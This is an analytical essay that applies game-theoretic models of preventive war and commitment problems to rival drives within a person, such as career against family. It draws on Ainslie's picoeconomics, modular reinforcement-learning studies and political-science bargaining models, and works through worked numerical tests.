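Modules that each plan as if they will be in control don't start preventive conflicts, but they can produce a stalemate. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of planning egocentric. In its simplest example, an agent can wait or pursue one of two goals, and pursuing either ends the episode, so it can't reach both. If each goal is worth 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.95, pursuing one scores 10. Waiting scores 9.5 + 9.5 = 19, because each module's estimate assumes the agent will pursue that module's goal on the next step, so the agent waits forever.

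Laroche and colleagues found the same thing in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with one module for each possible fruit location. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the modules instead predicted what the arbitrator would choose, the agent played almost perfectly with the same discount factor. The egocentric agent also played well once the researchers cut its discount factor to 0.4, which made distant fruit count for very little. So someone who spends years keeping both a career move and a family open, and pursues neither, may have drives that ignore each other's influence, whereas preventive conflict would look more decisive.

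A module also needs access to whatever signals the change. Laroche and colleagues proved that modules that predict the arbitrator's choice reach the best overall policy if every module has information about the whole situation. The guarantee doesn't hold when modules have only part of that information, as in Pac-Boy, although the method still worked well there. A career drive that responds only to events at work could miss a partner's growing impatience, which may be the best evidence that the drive's influence is about to fall.

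A drive needs more than information to foresee a shift in power. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave an agent four drives, each responsible for keeping one internal quantity near a set level, as a body does with water or sugar. Every drive received all four levels as input, so it had the information to tell which rival was about to become urgent. But the drives used Q-learning, which evaluates the future as if no rival would ever take over. They also had a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value.

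Despite this, the modular agent performed as well as or better than the best single-learner agents, with almost no random exploration. When the researchers fixed one of the four quantities at an extreme value halfway through, the modular agent kept the other three steady, while the single learner did not. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the principles behind such results may explain why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. If so, people could have drives that work well together without any foresight about their own influence.

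The modules may also need less foresight if an arbitrator learns which of them should choose the action in each situation. Simpkins and Isbell tested such an arbitrator on a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The rabbit did equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, instead built foresight into the modules' competition. Each module bids for the right to control the agent for the next few steps. How much it should bid depends on its control gain, which is the expected value to the module of winning control now minus that of losing. Both values account for later rounds and the other modules' bids in them. A module therefore has a preventive motive to bid higher if winning now would improve its position in rounds it would otherwise lose.

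Shabadi and Mallik tested the auction on a simulated robot that feeds wandering cats, scoring it by the number of requests it met minus the number that expired. It averaged 72.5 when every bidder paid and 49.4 when only the winner paid, while the best single-learner version averaged about −14. These scores don't measure whether any module used its turn to weaken a rival. When modules could bid without paying, they all overbid and the robot did worse. For drives, this suggests that if a drive loses nothing by producing a feeling of urgency, the strength of that feeling is a poor guide to how much is at stake.

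### Habits that forestall a rival without a forecast

Selection by reward, as in Ainslie's marketplace of behaviours, doesn't require an estimate of which drive will be in control later. Suppose a drinker wants to be sober but usually gives in on the way home. On some evenings they walk along the canal by chance instead of past the pubs. Those evenings end sober and the next mornings are better, so the canal gradually becomes the usual route. The route now protects the wish to be sober against the wish to drink, though the drinker may sincerely believe they take it for the scenery.

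Ainslie thinks trial and error of this kind can build even the higher mental functions, because foresight brings small but stable rewards. This is plausible because the animals that chose in advance to block a tempting reward presumably had no theory of their future preferences. But trial and error works only if the reward comes fairly soon, as it does on the canal route. The six-year postings would take too long to bring a reward, even if a person could repeat them.

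A more general weakness is that almost any lasting habit hinders some rival drive. Working late every evening hinders the family drive, even if the person simply likes the work. One check is whether the habit stops when the rival disappears. If the pubs close, a precaution based on a forecast should stop as soon as the drinker hears about it, and one that selection produced should fade over the following months. If the drinker is still walking along the canal years later, the reason for the walk was probably the ducks rather than avoiding the pubs.

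### Which drive would act preventively

Ainslie starts from an old division between lower and higher mental processes. Lower processes appear early in life, pursue goals with an obvious evolutionary use, and prevail by force. Higher processes develop later and prevail through organisation and foresight. In terms of rewards, short-range motives, which favour smaller, earlier rewards, compete with long-range motives, which favour larger, later ones.

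Combining this asymmetry with Fearon's argument, we should expect long-range motives to do most of the preventive suppression and short-range motives mostly to lose influence without resisting. At breakfast, John Cheever's wish to stay sober prevailed, but it was going to weaken by noon. This motive had foresight, so it had a reason to get him to pour the whiskey away. At noon his wish to drink prevailed, and it would weaken by the next morning. But a motive that only concerns today's drink gains nothing from controlling tomorrow morning. The long-range motive's patience also makes it more likely to act preventively.

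Short-range motives respond to their chances of success. Ainslie compares appetite to a pet that begs wherever its owner has even occasionally fed it. He cites a report by Stanley Schachter and colleagues that Orthodox Jews don't crave cigarettes on the Sabbath, when they never smoke. On this view, craving depends on how likely the person is to give in, much as a Sarsa module's values depend on what the agent actually does. But responding to its current chances doesn't make a motive sensitive to outcomes a year away.

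Foresight can also weaken ordinary self-restraint. Ainslie describes a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Turning down this cigarette then seems pointless, because it can no longer help her abstain tomorrow. But if she expected to smoke tomorrow and could still prevent it by spending the week somewhere that sells no cigarettes, her wish to quit would give her a strong reason to go. So a long-range motive that firmly expects to lose should rely less on resisting each temptation and more on changing what is possible later.

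If long-range motives do most of the suppressing, they will also cause most of the needless suppression. Ainslie notes that several schools of psychotherapy blame patients' misery on overgrown higher processes, of which Freud's punitive superego is the best known. This fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because the schools' theories are interpretations of what patients report.

Whether a motive counts as short-range or long-range depends on its rival. Ainslie's example is a person who drinks to control an urge to panic. Drinking is the longer-range motive compared with panicking, but the shorter-range one compared with staying sober. The asymmetry doesn't settle the case of the person choosing between the postings and a family, because both drives concern the next several decades. The career drive is the one with a reason to act preventively, but only because its influence will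 fall, and the person has to foresee that for themselves.

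## Testing one large shift

Suppose the person in the running example foresees the family drive's rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The career drive does better by fighting this year if what it can secure now is worth more than anything the family drive can credibly promise in return for peace. Powell turned this comparison into a test for states and political factions, so applying it to drives is an extension.

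### Deriving the test

With each year of contested time counting as 1, the total benefit available is

B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

which is 20 when δ is 0.95.

If the drives fight in year t, the rising drive can lock in

M_R(t) = p(t)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

and the declining drive can lock in

M_D(t) = (1 − p(t))(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

This year these are 5.4 for the family drive and 12.6 for the career drive.

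To keep the peace, the family drive has to offer the career drive at least 12.6. This year it can give up all the contested time, which is worth 1. It can't give more than that, because nobody can hand over next year's weekends in advance. From next year on, the family drive could lock in 12.6 by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 7.4 of the 20 for the career drive, and from a year's distance this is worth 0.95 × 7.4 = 7.03. The most that the rising drive can credibly offer is therefore

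1 + δ[B − M_R(t+1)]

or 8.03 in the example. The career drive gets 12.6 by fighting and no more than 8.03 by keeping the peace, so it suppresses the family drive.

The condition for fighting is thus M_D(t) > 1 + δ[B − M_R(t+1)]. Since 1 + δB is equal to B, it can also take the form

M_D(t) + δM_R(t+1) > B

In the example, the left side is 12.6 + 11.97 = 24.57, which is more than B, at 20. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) explains that in this version, the amounts the two sides can claim add up to more than there is to divide. The career drive can enforce its claim this year and the family drive its own next year, but no division of the time satisfies both.

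Subtracting both of this year's lock-in payoffs from each side gives Powell's one-step test:

δM_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)]

The left side is the growth in what the rising drive can lock in, after discounting next year's figure. The right side is the bargaining surplus. Here the growth is 11.97 − 5.4 = 6.57 and the surplus is 2. (Without discounting, the growth would be 7.2.)

With these payoffs, the factor 1 − δ cancels and the test shortens to

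δp(t+1) − p(t) > d / (1 − d)

In the example, the left side is 0.365, which is greater than 0.111, so the test is met. If the drives were extremely patient, with δ close to 1, any rise in p of more than about 0.111 would meet it. If p never changed, the left side would be slightly negative and the test could never be met.

Powell proved that when the condition holds, no peaceful outcome is stable, whichever side makes the offers. Each side is guaranteed at least its lock-in payoff, so it has a reason to fight if an arrangement gives it less at any point. If a shift is too small to meet the condition, peace is possible, but the drives may still fail to reach it.

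### Why the declining drive moves first

The family drive has no reason to start a fight this year. Fighting now would get it 5.4, but if it gave up all of this year's contested time and waited, it could lock in 12.6 next year, which is worth 11.97 today. The career drive, by contrast, can lock in 12.6 this year but only 5.4 next year.

Like the states in Fearon's account, the career drive acts to avoid a later settlement, which would leave it only 27 to 37 per cent of the contested time, rather than to defend itself from attack. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, makes the general point that saying the rival won't attack later is no argument against a preventive war.

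In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang separated the two fears in a laboratory game. A rising player and a declining player had two equal sums of money to divide, one per round, but they reached the second round only if they hadn't fought in the first. In each round, the rising player proposed a division and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight cost both players money and put both sums at stake. The declining player would probably win a fight in the first round but lose one in the second. Some declining players fought preventively even though the rising player could not attack, so they could not have been trying to forestall an attack.

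Suppose the family drive sincerely wants peace and offers the career drive all of this year's contested time and 65 per cent of every later year's. The career drive would get 13.35 and the family drive 6.65, more than either could get by fighting. But next year, the family drive would get 7 by keeping its promise and 12.6 by breaking it and fighting. Slantchev stresses that the rising side in this position isn't lying. Similarly, someone who says that moving in with a partner won't change how much they work may mean it. Even the smallest promise that would satisfy the career drive, about 61 per cent of each later year, would hold only if the family drive lost about 4.8 units, or nearly five years of contested time, by breaking it.

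Among people, sincere talk seems to help more than this argument implies. Abbink and colleagues found fewer preventive fights when players could exchange messages beforehand, even though the messages were not binding. In another version, the rising player could commit to the second-round offer. In theory, this should have ended the fighting, but the reduction was much smaller. The players may have cared about fairness or keeping their word. It is unknown whether anything similar keeps one drive from exploiting another.

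MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Bargaining Model of War* compare the rising state's broken promise to everyday failures to save money or exercise, and more tentatively to dating and marriage. The cases are alike in that today's intention can't bind tomorrow's behaviour. But the preference reversals Ainslie describes can also explain such failures, so the failures don't show that Powell's mechanism operates within people.

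### How far the numbers would have to move

The example's figures are invented, so the table changes one figure at a time to show how far each could be from the truth before the result changes.

| Figure | Value in the example | Peace becomes possible if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of fighting, d | 0.1 | above about 0.27 |
| Discount factor, δ | 0.95 | below about 0.59 |
| One-year rise in p, starting from 0.3 | 0.4 | below about 0.13 |

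A cost of 0.27 is equivalent to losing 5.3 years of contested time at once. If d were above about 0.39, the career drive would have no reason to fight even if the family drive were certain to win from next year on. Abbink and colleagues found that very high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive fights, but only when the rising player offered as much as possible in the first round. A cost above the threshold might therefore not prevent a fight if the family drive insisted on some weekends this year.

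A more patient drive has more reason to fight over influence it expects to lose, even though patience usually helps people cooperate. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) reach the same prediction with a model in which conflict changes the future balance of power. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this prediction in a laboratory game in which participants' bargaining strength changed. According to Abbink and colleagues, Tingley found that preventive fights became more common when the future counted for more.

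The threshold of 0.59 also depends on the damage being permanent, because a less patient person minds a loss spread over a lifetime much less than one that comes immediately. If the fight did all its damage at once, and that damage equaled the loss of two years of contested time whatever the person's δ, peace would be possible at any δ below about 0.88. Many inner struggles probably do most of their damage quickly, so a person could be fairly patient and still have no reason for preventive suppression.

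In the model, a rise from 0.3 to 0.44 in one year would meet the test, but a rise to 0.43 would not. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, a smaller shift reduced preventive fighting, but the difference was far less clear-cut than the theory predicts. So a shift well above the threshold is better evidence of a motive to fight than one just above it.

The person may also be unsure whether the change will happen. If they think the family drive will either rise to 0.7 next year or stay at 0.3 for good, the shift meets the test only if they give the rise at least a one-in-three chance. Slantchev notes that optimism can prevent conflict, because a declining side that thinks its decline may be mild has a reason to risk the decline instead of fighting. For the same reason, a person who half expects to lose interest in having children could leave both possibilities open.

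Small errors in several figures can matter more than a large error in one. If the family drive's probability of winning will rise only from 0.4 to 0.6, the test is still met, because 0.17 is greater than 0.111. If instead a fight destroys a fifth of the benefit rather than a tenth, the test is also met, because 0.365 is greater than 0.25. If both corrections apply, peace becomes possible, because 0.17 is less than 0.25. Both corrections could easily be needed, since p and d are hard to measure.

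The shift also matters less if the losing drive always keeps part of the contested time. With the example's other figures unchanged, peace becomes possible once the loser is guaranteed about a third of that time. For instance, the postings abroad might come with long leave that the family drive would keep even if the career drive won completely.

### Who keeps what peace saves

The figure of 8.03 assumes that from next year on, the family drive will give the career drive everything the two save by not fighting. Fearon assumed the opposite for states, that once the rising state is strong, it demands so much that the declining state is only just willing to accept. In that case, the career drive would get 5.4 from next year on, and peace would be worth only 1 + 0.95 × 5.4 = 6.13.

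Fearon's condition for preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of war. When δ is close to 1, the right side is close to zero, so even a small shift leads to war. With the running example's figures and Powell's measure of cost, a one-year rise in p of only about 0.02 would be enough, instead of 0.13.

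Two simpler versions from university courses, both with two rounds and no discounting, show how much the result depends on this assumption. In the version from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rising side keeps the later savings, the costs of fighting cancel out, and the declining side fights whenever its rival's chance of winning will more than double. In Slantchev's version, the rising side offers as much as it credibly can. In his example, the declining side's chance of winning falls from 3/4 to 1/3, so its rival's more than doubles, from 1/4 to 2/3. Even so, the declining side fights only if the two sides' combined costs are less than a sixth of one round's benefit.

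A rise in p of about 0.02 to 0.13 could therefore lead the two drives to either peace or suppression, depending on how much the family drive takes once it is strong. The drives in Ainslie's marketplace of rewards have no obvious reason to leave anything for a rival. If real drives are like that, Fearon's assumption fits them better, and Powell's test will miss some cases in which a declining drive has a reason to fight.

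### When the victory wears off

The analysis so far has assumed that the winner of a fight keeps control forever. But the six-year postings would end, and the family drive could then return with its greater influence. Neither Powell nor Fearon calculates the value of a temporary victory, so the calculation below adapts their payoffs to this case.

Suppose that winning gives a drive control for k years and that the family drive's influence rises in the meantime as expected. If the career drive fights, its average yearly gain over those k years is the same as in a permanent fight. Afterwards it can lock in only 5.4, because by then it is the weaker drive. The fight is therefore worth

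12.6(1 − δ^k) + 5.4δ^k = 12.6 − 7.2δ^k

With δ at 0.95, fighting is worth 7.82 if control lasts eight years and 8.06 if it lasts nine. The best credible offer is worth 8.03, so fighting is better only if control lasts at least nine years. Six years of control would make fighting worth 7.31, so by this comparison the postings are a mistake even for the career drive.

However, this comparison is biased against fighting because it assumes that the family drive would be as generous as it credibly could be without a fight, but would leave the career drive with the bare minimum after one. In the table below, each column uses the same assumption about the family drive's later generosity whether or not the drives fight first.

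| Career drive's choice | Family drive later keeps all the savings from peace | Career drive later gets all the savings from peace |
|---|---|---|
| No fight | 6.13 | 8.03 |
| Fight for 2 years of control | 6.10 | 7.91 |
| Fight for 3 years of control | 6.43 | 8.14 |
| Fight for 6 years of control | 7.31 | 8.78 |
| Fight for 9 years of control | 8.06 | 9.32 |
| Fight for permanent control | 12.60 | 12.60 |

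Three years of control are enough to make fighting worthwhile under either assumption, so the postings would serve the career drive's ends after all. Even under assumptions unfavorable to fighting, it becomes worthwhile at nine years.

Lasting damage would raise that figure. In the formula, the harm ends when control ends, but friendships that lapse during six years abroad may not come back. If a fight permanently removed a tenth of the benefit, and a second fight would remove a tenth of what was left, the career drive could lock in only 4.86 afterwards. Control would then have to last eleven years rather than nine.

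The length of the contract may be a poor guide to k, because someone who goes abroad at thirty-six may no longer be able to have children at forty-two.

Suppression might also hold back the shift itself. If the family drive is no stronger when control ends than it was at the start, the career drive can fight again on the same terms, and a series of temporary victories could be worth as much as a permanent one. *Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) models a similar cycle in counterterrorism, in which a government attacks a group to destroy its capacity and gains a period of quiet while the group recovers. A person who keeps renewing a two-year posting abroad could be doing something similar if living there keeps them from meeting anyone they would want to settle down with.

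## Testing a slow shift

The family drive's rise from 0.3 to 0.7 within a year required a sudden event, but most people change more slowly. If the same rise takes four or ten years, the career drive may seem to have no reason to fight, since it never loses much in any one year.

A slow shift in power can still give the declining drive a reason to start a preventive conflict, because small yearly shifts can add up to one too large for any credible promise to offset. But the declining drive has to look further ahead, and a victory has to last much longer to be worth the fight. Both requirements are probably harder for drives to meet than for states.

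### Why gradual shifts look safe

In 1999, Powell modelled a rising state whose chance of winning a war goes up by the same amount in every period until the shift is over. Both states know the schedule in advance. In each period, the declining state either attacks or proposes a new division of territory, and the rising state can accept it, reject it or attack. Powell showed that war is certain if the states are patient enough and each increase is larger than their combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of what is in dispute.

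This condition depends on the size of each step, not on the total rise. A state could go from almost no chance of winning to near certainty, and the condition would give no reason to expect war as long as each step was small. By the one-step test in Powell (2006), a family drive that gains 0.1 a year gives no reason to fight either. With d at 0.1, each step would have to exceed 0.111, even if the drives were very patient.

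Powell concluded that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain war in this way, though he admitted that realistic values for such a simple model are very hard to find. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he again concedes that the shift his condition requires looks very large. One reason to doubt that such large shifts occur is that states can partly offset a shock by spending more on arms. In a later model of how states consolidate, Powell (2012) found that factions fight while power is shifting rapidly and make deals when it shifts slowly or not at all.

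Nobody seems to have measured how quickly drives gain or lose influence. But if their influence changes mostly through ageing and habit, Powell's results suggest that the drives should rarely have a reason to fight.

### Adding up the steps

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) analysed shifts that last for any number of periods, still with complete information, and proved that war follows under broader conditions than earlier work had shown. In his model, a slow shift can cause preventive war if it persists, and the war may come only after a delay. He presents this as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older account in which major wars result from one state catching up with another over decades.

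Applying the argument to drives is an extension. Suppose the two drives stay at peace for n years from year t. However they have divided the time until then, the family drive can start a fight in year t + n and lock in M_R(t+n), so it will not accept a future worth less than that. From today's distance, its claim is worth δⁿM_R(t+n). The most that the career drive can get by keeping the peace is therefore

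B − δⁿM_R(t+n)

This is a generous limit, since to reach it the family drive would have to give up all the contested time for n years. If the career drive can lock in more than this by fighting now, peace cannot be relied on to last. The cumulative test is thus

M_D(t) + δⁿM_R(t+n) > B

and with the payoffs of the running example it becomes

δⁿp(t+n) − p(t) > d / (1 − d)

The one-step test sets n to 1. The cumulative test also checks every later year, and a shift meets it if the inequality holds in at least one year.

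Suppose the family drive's probability of winning rises by 0.1 a year for four years, from 0.3 to 0.7. As before, d is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.111. The last column of the table uses whichever later year gives the highest figure.

| Year | Family drive's p | One-step figure | Highest cumulative figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.132 |
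| 4 | 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

The one-step figure is below the threshold every year, but the cumulative figure is above it for the first three years. In year 1, the career drive can lock in 12.6 units of contested time. Four years later, the family drive will be able to lock in the same amount, which is worth 10.26 units in year 1. These claims add up to 22.86 units, but there are only 20 to divide.

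The one-step test misses this because it compares each year's shift with the whole bargaining surplus, which is the 2 units the drives save by never fighting. A career drive that relied on this test would set the same 2 units against its losses in each of the four years, although the drives can save them only once.

If a shift meets the cumulative test for some n, the drives cannot be certain of reaching year t + n without a fight. The fight may not come in year t, because the career drive might do better by waiting a while first. A shift that fails the test may still lead to a fight, since the condition is sufficient for conflict but not necessary.

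### Ten years and eleven

If the family drive rises over ten years, in equal steps of 0.04, the shift just meets the cumulative test. The family drive's eventual claim of 12.6 is worth 7.54 today, and adding the career drive's 12.6 gives 20.14. If the rise takes eleven years, the total is 19.77, which fails the test, and no other pair of years meets it either.

Peace is therefore possible in the eleven-year case. For example, the family drive could give up all the contested time for eleven years and take 63 per cent of it from then on. This arrangement is worth 12.83 to the career drive and 7.17 to the family drive, and neither could do better by fighting at any point. But it is very lopsided. If the family drive claimed even three months' worth of contested time in the first year, the career drive would do better by fighting. And a person who put off having children for eleven years might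 find it was too late.

The arrangement also depends on the family drive leaving the career drive 37 per cent even once the family drive could push for more. In the main example of *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell instead assumes, as Fearon did, that the rising side keeps everything saved by not fighting. The rising side can then credibly promise at most all of today's benefits plus whatever the declining side could get by fighting in the next period.

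With the running example's figures, the career drive fights under this assumption even if the rise takes as long as eighteen years. If the rise takes eleven to eighteen years, the shift does not meet the cumulative test and a peaceful arrangement exists, but a family drive that keeps all the savings cannot offer the career drive enough to prevent a fight.

The exact cut-off of ten years means little, because it depends heavily on invented figures. If a fight destroyed a fifth of the benefits instead of a tenth, the longest rise that met the test would be four years.

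### Duration and patience

The one-step test also depends on the length of a period, which is arbitrary. Suppose the original rise from 0.3 to 0.7 happens steadily over one year. With yearly periods, the one-step figure is 0.365, far above the threshold of 0.111. With quarterly periods, p rises by 0.1 at each step and the highest one-step figure is 0.095, so the shift seems safe. With monthly periods, the figure is about 0.032.

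Dividing the year into shorter periods doesn't change the person. The family drive still gains 0.4 over the year, and the cumulative figure for the whole year is still 0.365. But if the periods were short enough, the one-step test would never detect a smooth shift of any size, because the career drive always loses very little by waiting one more day. It could keep waiting until it had lost most of its influence.

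Whether a shift is slow enough therefore depends on how long the whole shift takes compared with how quickly the declining drive discounts the future, so the number of steps is a poor guide. For a rise from 0.3 to 0.7, with d at 0.1, the shift has to finish before discounting reduces the weight of a future benefit by about 41 per cent.

| Discount factor per year | Time for a benefit to lose half its weight | Longest even rise that meets the cumulative test |
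|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 years | 5 years |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.98 | 34 years | 26 years |
| 0.99 | 69 years | 52 years |

A 25-year change is slow for one drive and fast for another. If long-range motives are more patient, as Ainslie's account implies, they have the most reason to resist a gradual loss of influence.

The table assumes exponential discounting. With a δ of 0.95, exponential discounting gives a benefit ten years away a weight of 0.60 and one twenty years away a weight of 0.36. A hyperbolic curve with the same weight for next year gives 0.66 and 0.49. For a drive that discounts hyperbolically, the losses at the end of a very slow shift would count for more than the table suggests.

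### Where slowness does protect

The cumulative test assumes that the declining drive can foresee the whole shift. A drive that expects its rival to gain a little next year and then stop in effect uses the one-step test, so it will let a gradual shift happen. Looking two years ahead would give the career drive a reason to fight in the four-year case, but in the ten-year case it would have to look at least eight years ahead.

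Projection bias, which makes people underestimate how much they will change, also matters more when the change is slow. If the person forecasts only half of the sudden one-year rise, the career drive still has a reason to fight. If they forecast only half of the four-year rise, it doesn't, because the figure falls to 0.107, just below the threshold.

The test also assumes the winner keeps control forever. The next table extends the earlier calculation for temporary control to give the shortest period of control that would make fighting in the first year worthwhile for the career drive, assuming the family drive's influence grows on schedule in the meantime.

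| Time the rise takes | Career drive later gets all the savings from peace | Family drive later keeps all the savings from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| 10 years | 70 years | 24 years |

Six years of postings abroad are long enough to be worth the damage if the rise takes a year, but too short under either assumption if it takes four years or more. If it takes ten years, the career drive would need to have control for most of the person's remaining working life, or to take a nearly irreversible step, such as sterilisation.

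A state that conquers its rival may hold the territory for generations, but most changes a person makes to themselves wear off within a few years. When the influence of drives shifts gradually, this is a better reason to expect peace between them than the small size of each year's change. This protection against conflict disappears if suppressing a rival drive also stops it from growing.

### Conflict that comes late

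If a fight is coming, the career drive does better to fight immediately than to take a few years of concessions first, given the steady shifts above and permanent control for the winner. In the four-year case, fighting in the first year secures 12.6. Waiting a year gives the career drive at most one unit of contested time, after which it can secure 10.8 by fighting, for a total of at most 11.26 when discounted to today. In the ten-year case, waiting a year is worth at most 12.29, still less than 12.6. If the family drive's probability of winning starts at 0.3, waiting is better only if that probability will rise by less than about 0.02 in the coming year.

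The career drive's motive also weakens as the shift proceeds, because the drive has less left to lose. The motive is gone by year 4 in the four-year case and by year 2 in the ten-year case. So a career drive that somehow missed its chance could later be better off settling.

Both drives can be better off waiting if the shift starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the family drive gains only 0.01 a year for three years, while the person is single and busy, and then 0.1 a year for four years, once friends start having children and the person meets someone. The shift meets the cumulative test from the beginning, so the drives cannot count on lasting peace. But in the first year, both do better by delaying the fight if the career drive gets between about 80 and 90 per cent of the contested time. The same is roughly true in the second and third years. In the fourth year, the family drive is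 about to gain 0.1, and even a full year of concessions would not make up for the influence the career drive would lose by waiting.

This is one way the delay Krainin found could arise between drives. Three quiet years would not show that the career and family drives had resolved their conflict. By the time the person signed up for the postings, the family drive's probability of winning would have risen only from 0.30 to 0.33, so an observer looking for a recent change to explain the decision would find very little.

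## Testing influence that comes and goes with the situation

The career drive in the last two tests lost influence permanently, but most drives regain it. Hunger fades after a meal and returns by evening. Bob the vegan may set aside his principles at his family's Christmas dinner, but he will follow them again when he shops in January.

Suppose the person choosing between career and family works for a firm that posts them in alternate years to head office and to their home town, near their partner and parents. The family drive's probability of winning a fight, p, is 0.3 in head-office years and 0.7 in home years.

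Drives that take turns have little to fight about if a fight decides only the current turn, since whichever gives way this year will be in charge next year. They have more to fight about if a drive can use its own turn to abolish the other's.

### Repeated and stochastic games

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation again and again. Patient players can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other later.

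Suppose p is fixed at 0.5, with δ at 0.95 and the cost of fighting, d, at 0.1 as before. Either drive can then lock in 9 units of contested time by fighting, while an even split is worth 10 to each. If the career drive breaks the arrangement and takes 80 per cent of one year's contested time, it gains 0.3 units. But if the family drive then fights from next year on, the career drive gets 9 units instead of 10, a loss worth 0.95 today. The career drive therefore does better by keeping to the split, as it would at any δ above about 0.86. Ainslie's dieter faces much the same choice every day and fears setting a bad precedent.

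Patience makes cooperation possible in a repeated game but doesn't guarantee it, because constant fighting can be stable too.

In a stochastic game, the situation can change from one period to the next. The change can depend on the present situation, the players' actions and chance. It can also follow a fixed timetable, as the alternating postings do. In *14.770-Fall 2017 Recitation 7 Notes*, a set of slides for an MIT course, Gitmez (2017) says that patient players cooperate easily in repeated games but less easily when the environment changes. Powell proved that his condition for unavoidable conflict can hold in a stochastic game but never in a repeated one.

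### When each drive can end the alternation

Powell's models concern states and political factions, so applying them to alternating drives extends them. The first case assumes that a victory lasts forever. In a head-office year, the career drive might get the person to accept a permanent post abroad, and a fight is worth 12.6 units to it, given its chance of winning. If it holds back, the family drive can lock in 12.6 units next year, perhaps by getting the person to resign and buy into a partner's business at home. After discounting, the two claims total 24.57 units, but only 20 are available, so peace fails. The totals are the same as for a single permanent rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

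Being strong again in two years won't help the career drive if the family drive wins permanently next year, because the career drive will have no more turns.

In the single shift, only the declining drive had a reason to fight, but here each drive has one whenever it is strong, because it is about to decline. In a home year, the family drive has a reason to fight before the person goes back to head office.

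A swing as small as 0.43 to 0.57 meets the test if the other figures stay the same. Shorter turns don't make the drives safer either. If the person's situation changed every day instead of every year, the two claims would add up to about 126 per cent of the total, compared with 123 per cent in the yearly case, because the rival's turn would be so close that discounting would barely reduce its claim.

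Real situations rarely change on a timetable, so the next table adds cases in which the change is random. In those cases, the family drive waits for its first year in charge and then locks in 12.6 units. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a change each year, that first year might come soon or decades from now. The claim's present value, averaged over all the possible dates, is 8.26.

| How often the situation changes | How long a victory lasts | Sum of the two claims, against 20 available |
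|---|---|---|
| Every year | Forever | 24.57 |
| With a one-in-two chance each year | Forever | 24.00 |
| With a one-in-ten chance each year | Forever | 20.86 |
| With a one-in-twenty chance each year | Forever | 18.74 |
| Every year | Two years | 24.57 |
| Every year | One year | 17.73 |

If victories are permanent, peace is possible only when the chance that the situation changes is below about 7.5 per cent a year, so a situation must last more than thirteen years on average. Few of the situations that give one drive or another more influence last that long.

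### When a victory ends with the situation

The last row of the table shows what happens if a victory, and the harm from the fight, last only as long as the situation. If the career drive fights in a head-office year, it gets on average 63 per cent of that year's contested time. The following year the family drive is in charge and can fight, which leaves the career drive with 27 per cent. If this goes on forever, the career drive gets 9.09 units, counting from a year in which it is strong. An even split every year would give it 10.

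The drives are now almost in a repeated game. A drive that starts a fight during its turn gets 0.63 of a year instead of 0.5, but its rival can retaliate within a year. The even split is stable at any δ above about 0.57. When victories are permanent, however, peace is possible only at a δ below about 0.59. So two drives with a δ of 0.95 can keep the peace only if a fight settles just the current turn rather than every later turn too.

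Most everyday contests probably belong in the peaceful case. If Bob eats the chicken on Christmas Day, that settles very little about what he buys in January. Someone who works through a Wednesday evening can still choose how to spend Saturday.

But a victory only has to last through the rival's next turn to cause trouble. A two-year victory covers the drive's own turn and the rival's, and runs out just as the first drive is in charge again and can fight on the same terms. A series of such victories is worth 12.6, exactly as much as a permanent one. If John Cheever had poured away his whiskey at breakfast, the precaution would only have had to work until the evening, because by the next morning his wish to stay sober would have been strong enough to repeat it. The precaution would have failed if he had gone to the shop at noon to buy more.

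### Parties that alternate in office

Political parties also take turns in office, and de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, studied when they will leave each other's policies in place. As Powell presents the model, party A holds office in any period with probability γ and party B with probability 1 − γ. The party in office enacts its own policy and decides whether to overturn the other's. A party's payoff for a period is 1 if only its own policy is in place, β if both are, and 0 if only the other's is.

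If each party always overturns the other's policy, A averages γ per period over the long run and B averages 1 − γ. If neither ever does, each averages β. Very patient parties therefore both prefer reciprocity if β exceeds both γ and 1 − γ. They can sustain it by threatening to stop cooperating permanently after a single breach.

When β is 0.7 and the parties hold office equally often, reciprocity gives each party 0.7 and constant overturning gives each 0.5, so reciprocity can hold. If A governs only a fifth of the time, B gets 0.8 from constant overturning and no longer has a reason to cooperate. Somewhat less patient parties, with a δ of 0.95, can sustain reciprocity until one holds office about 68 per cent of the time.

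This conflicts with an earlier, less formal theory by the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that uncertainty about staying in office leads parties to restrict their agencies with protective rules that make the agencies work less well. De Figueiredo replied that uncertainty is greatest when the parties have equal chances, and that cooperation is easiest then. Unlike a party that nearly always governs, a party that may soon be out of office has reason to fear retaliation.

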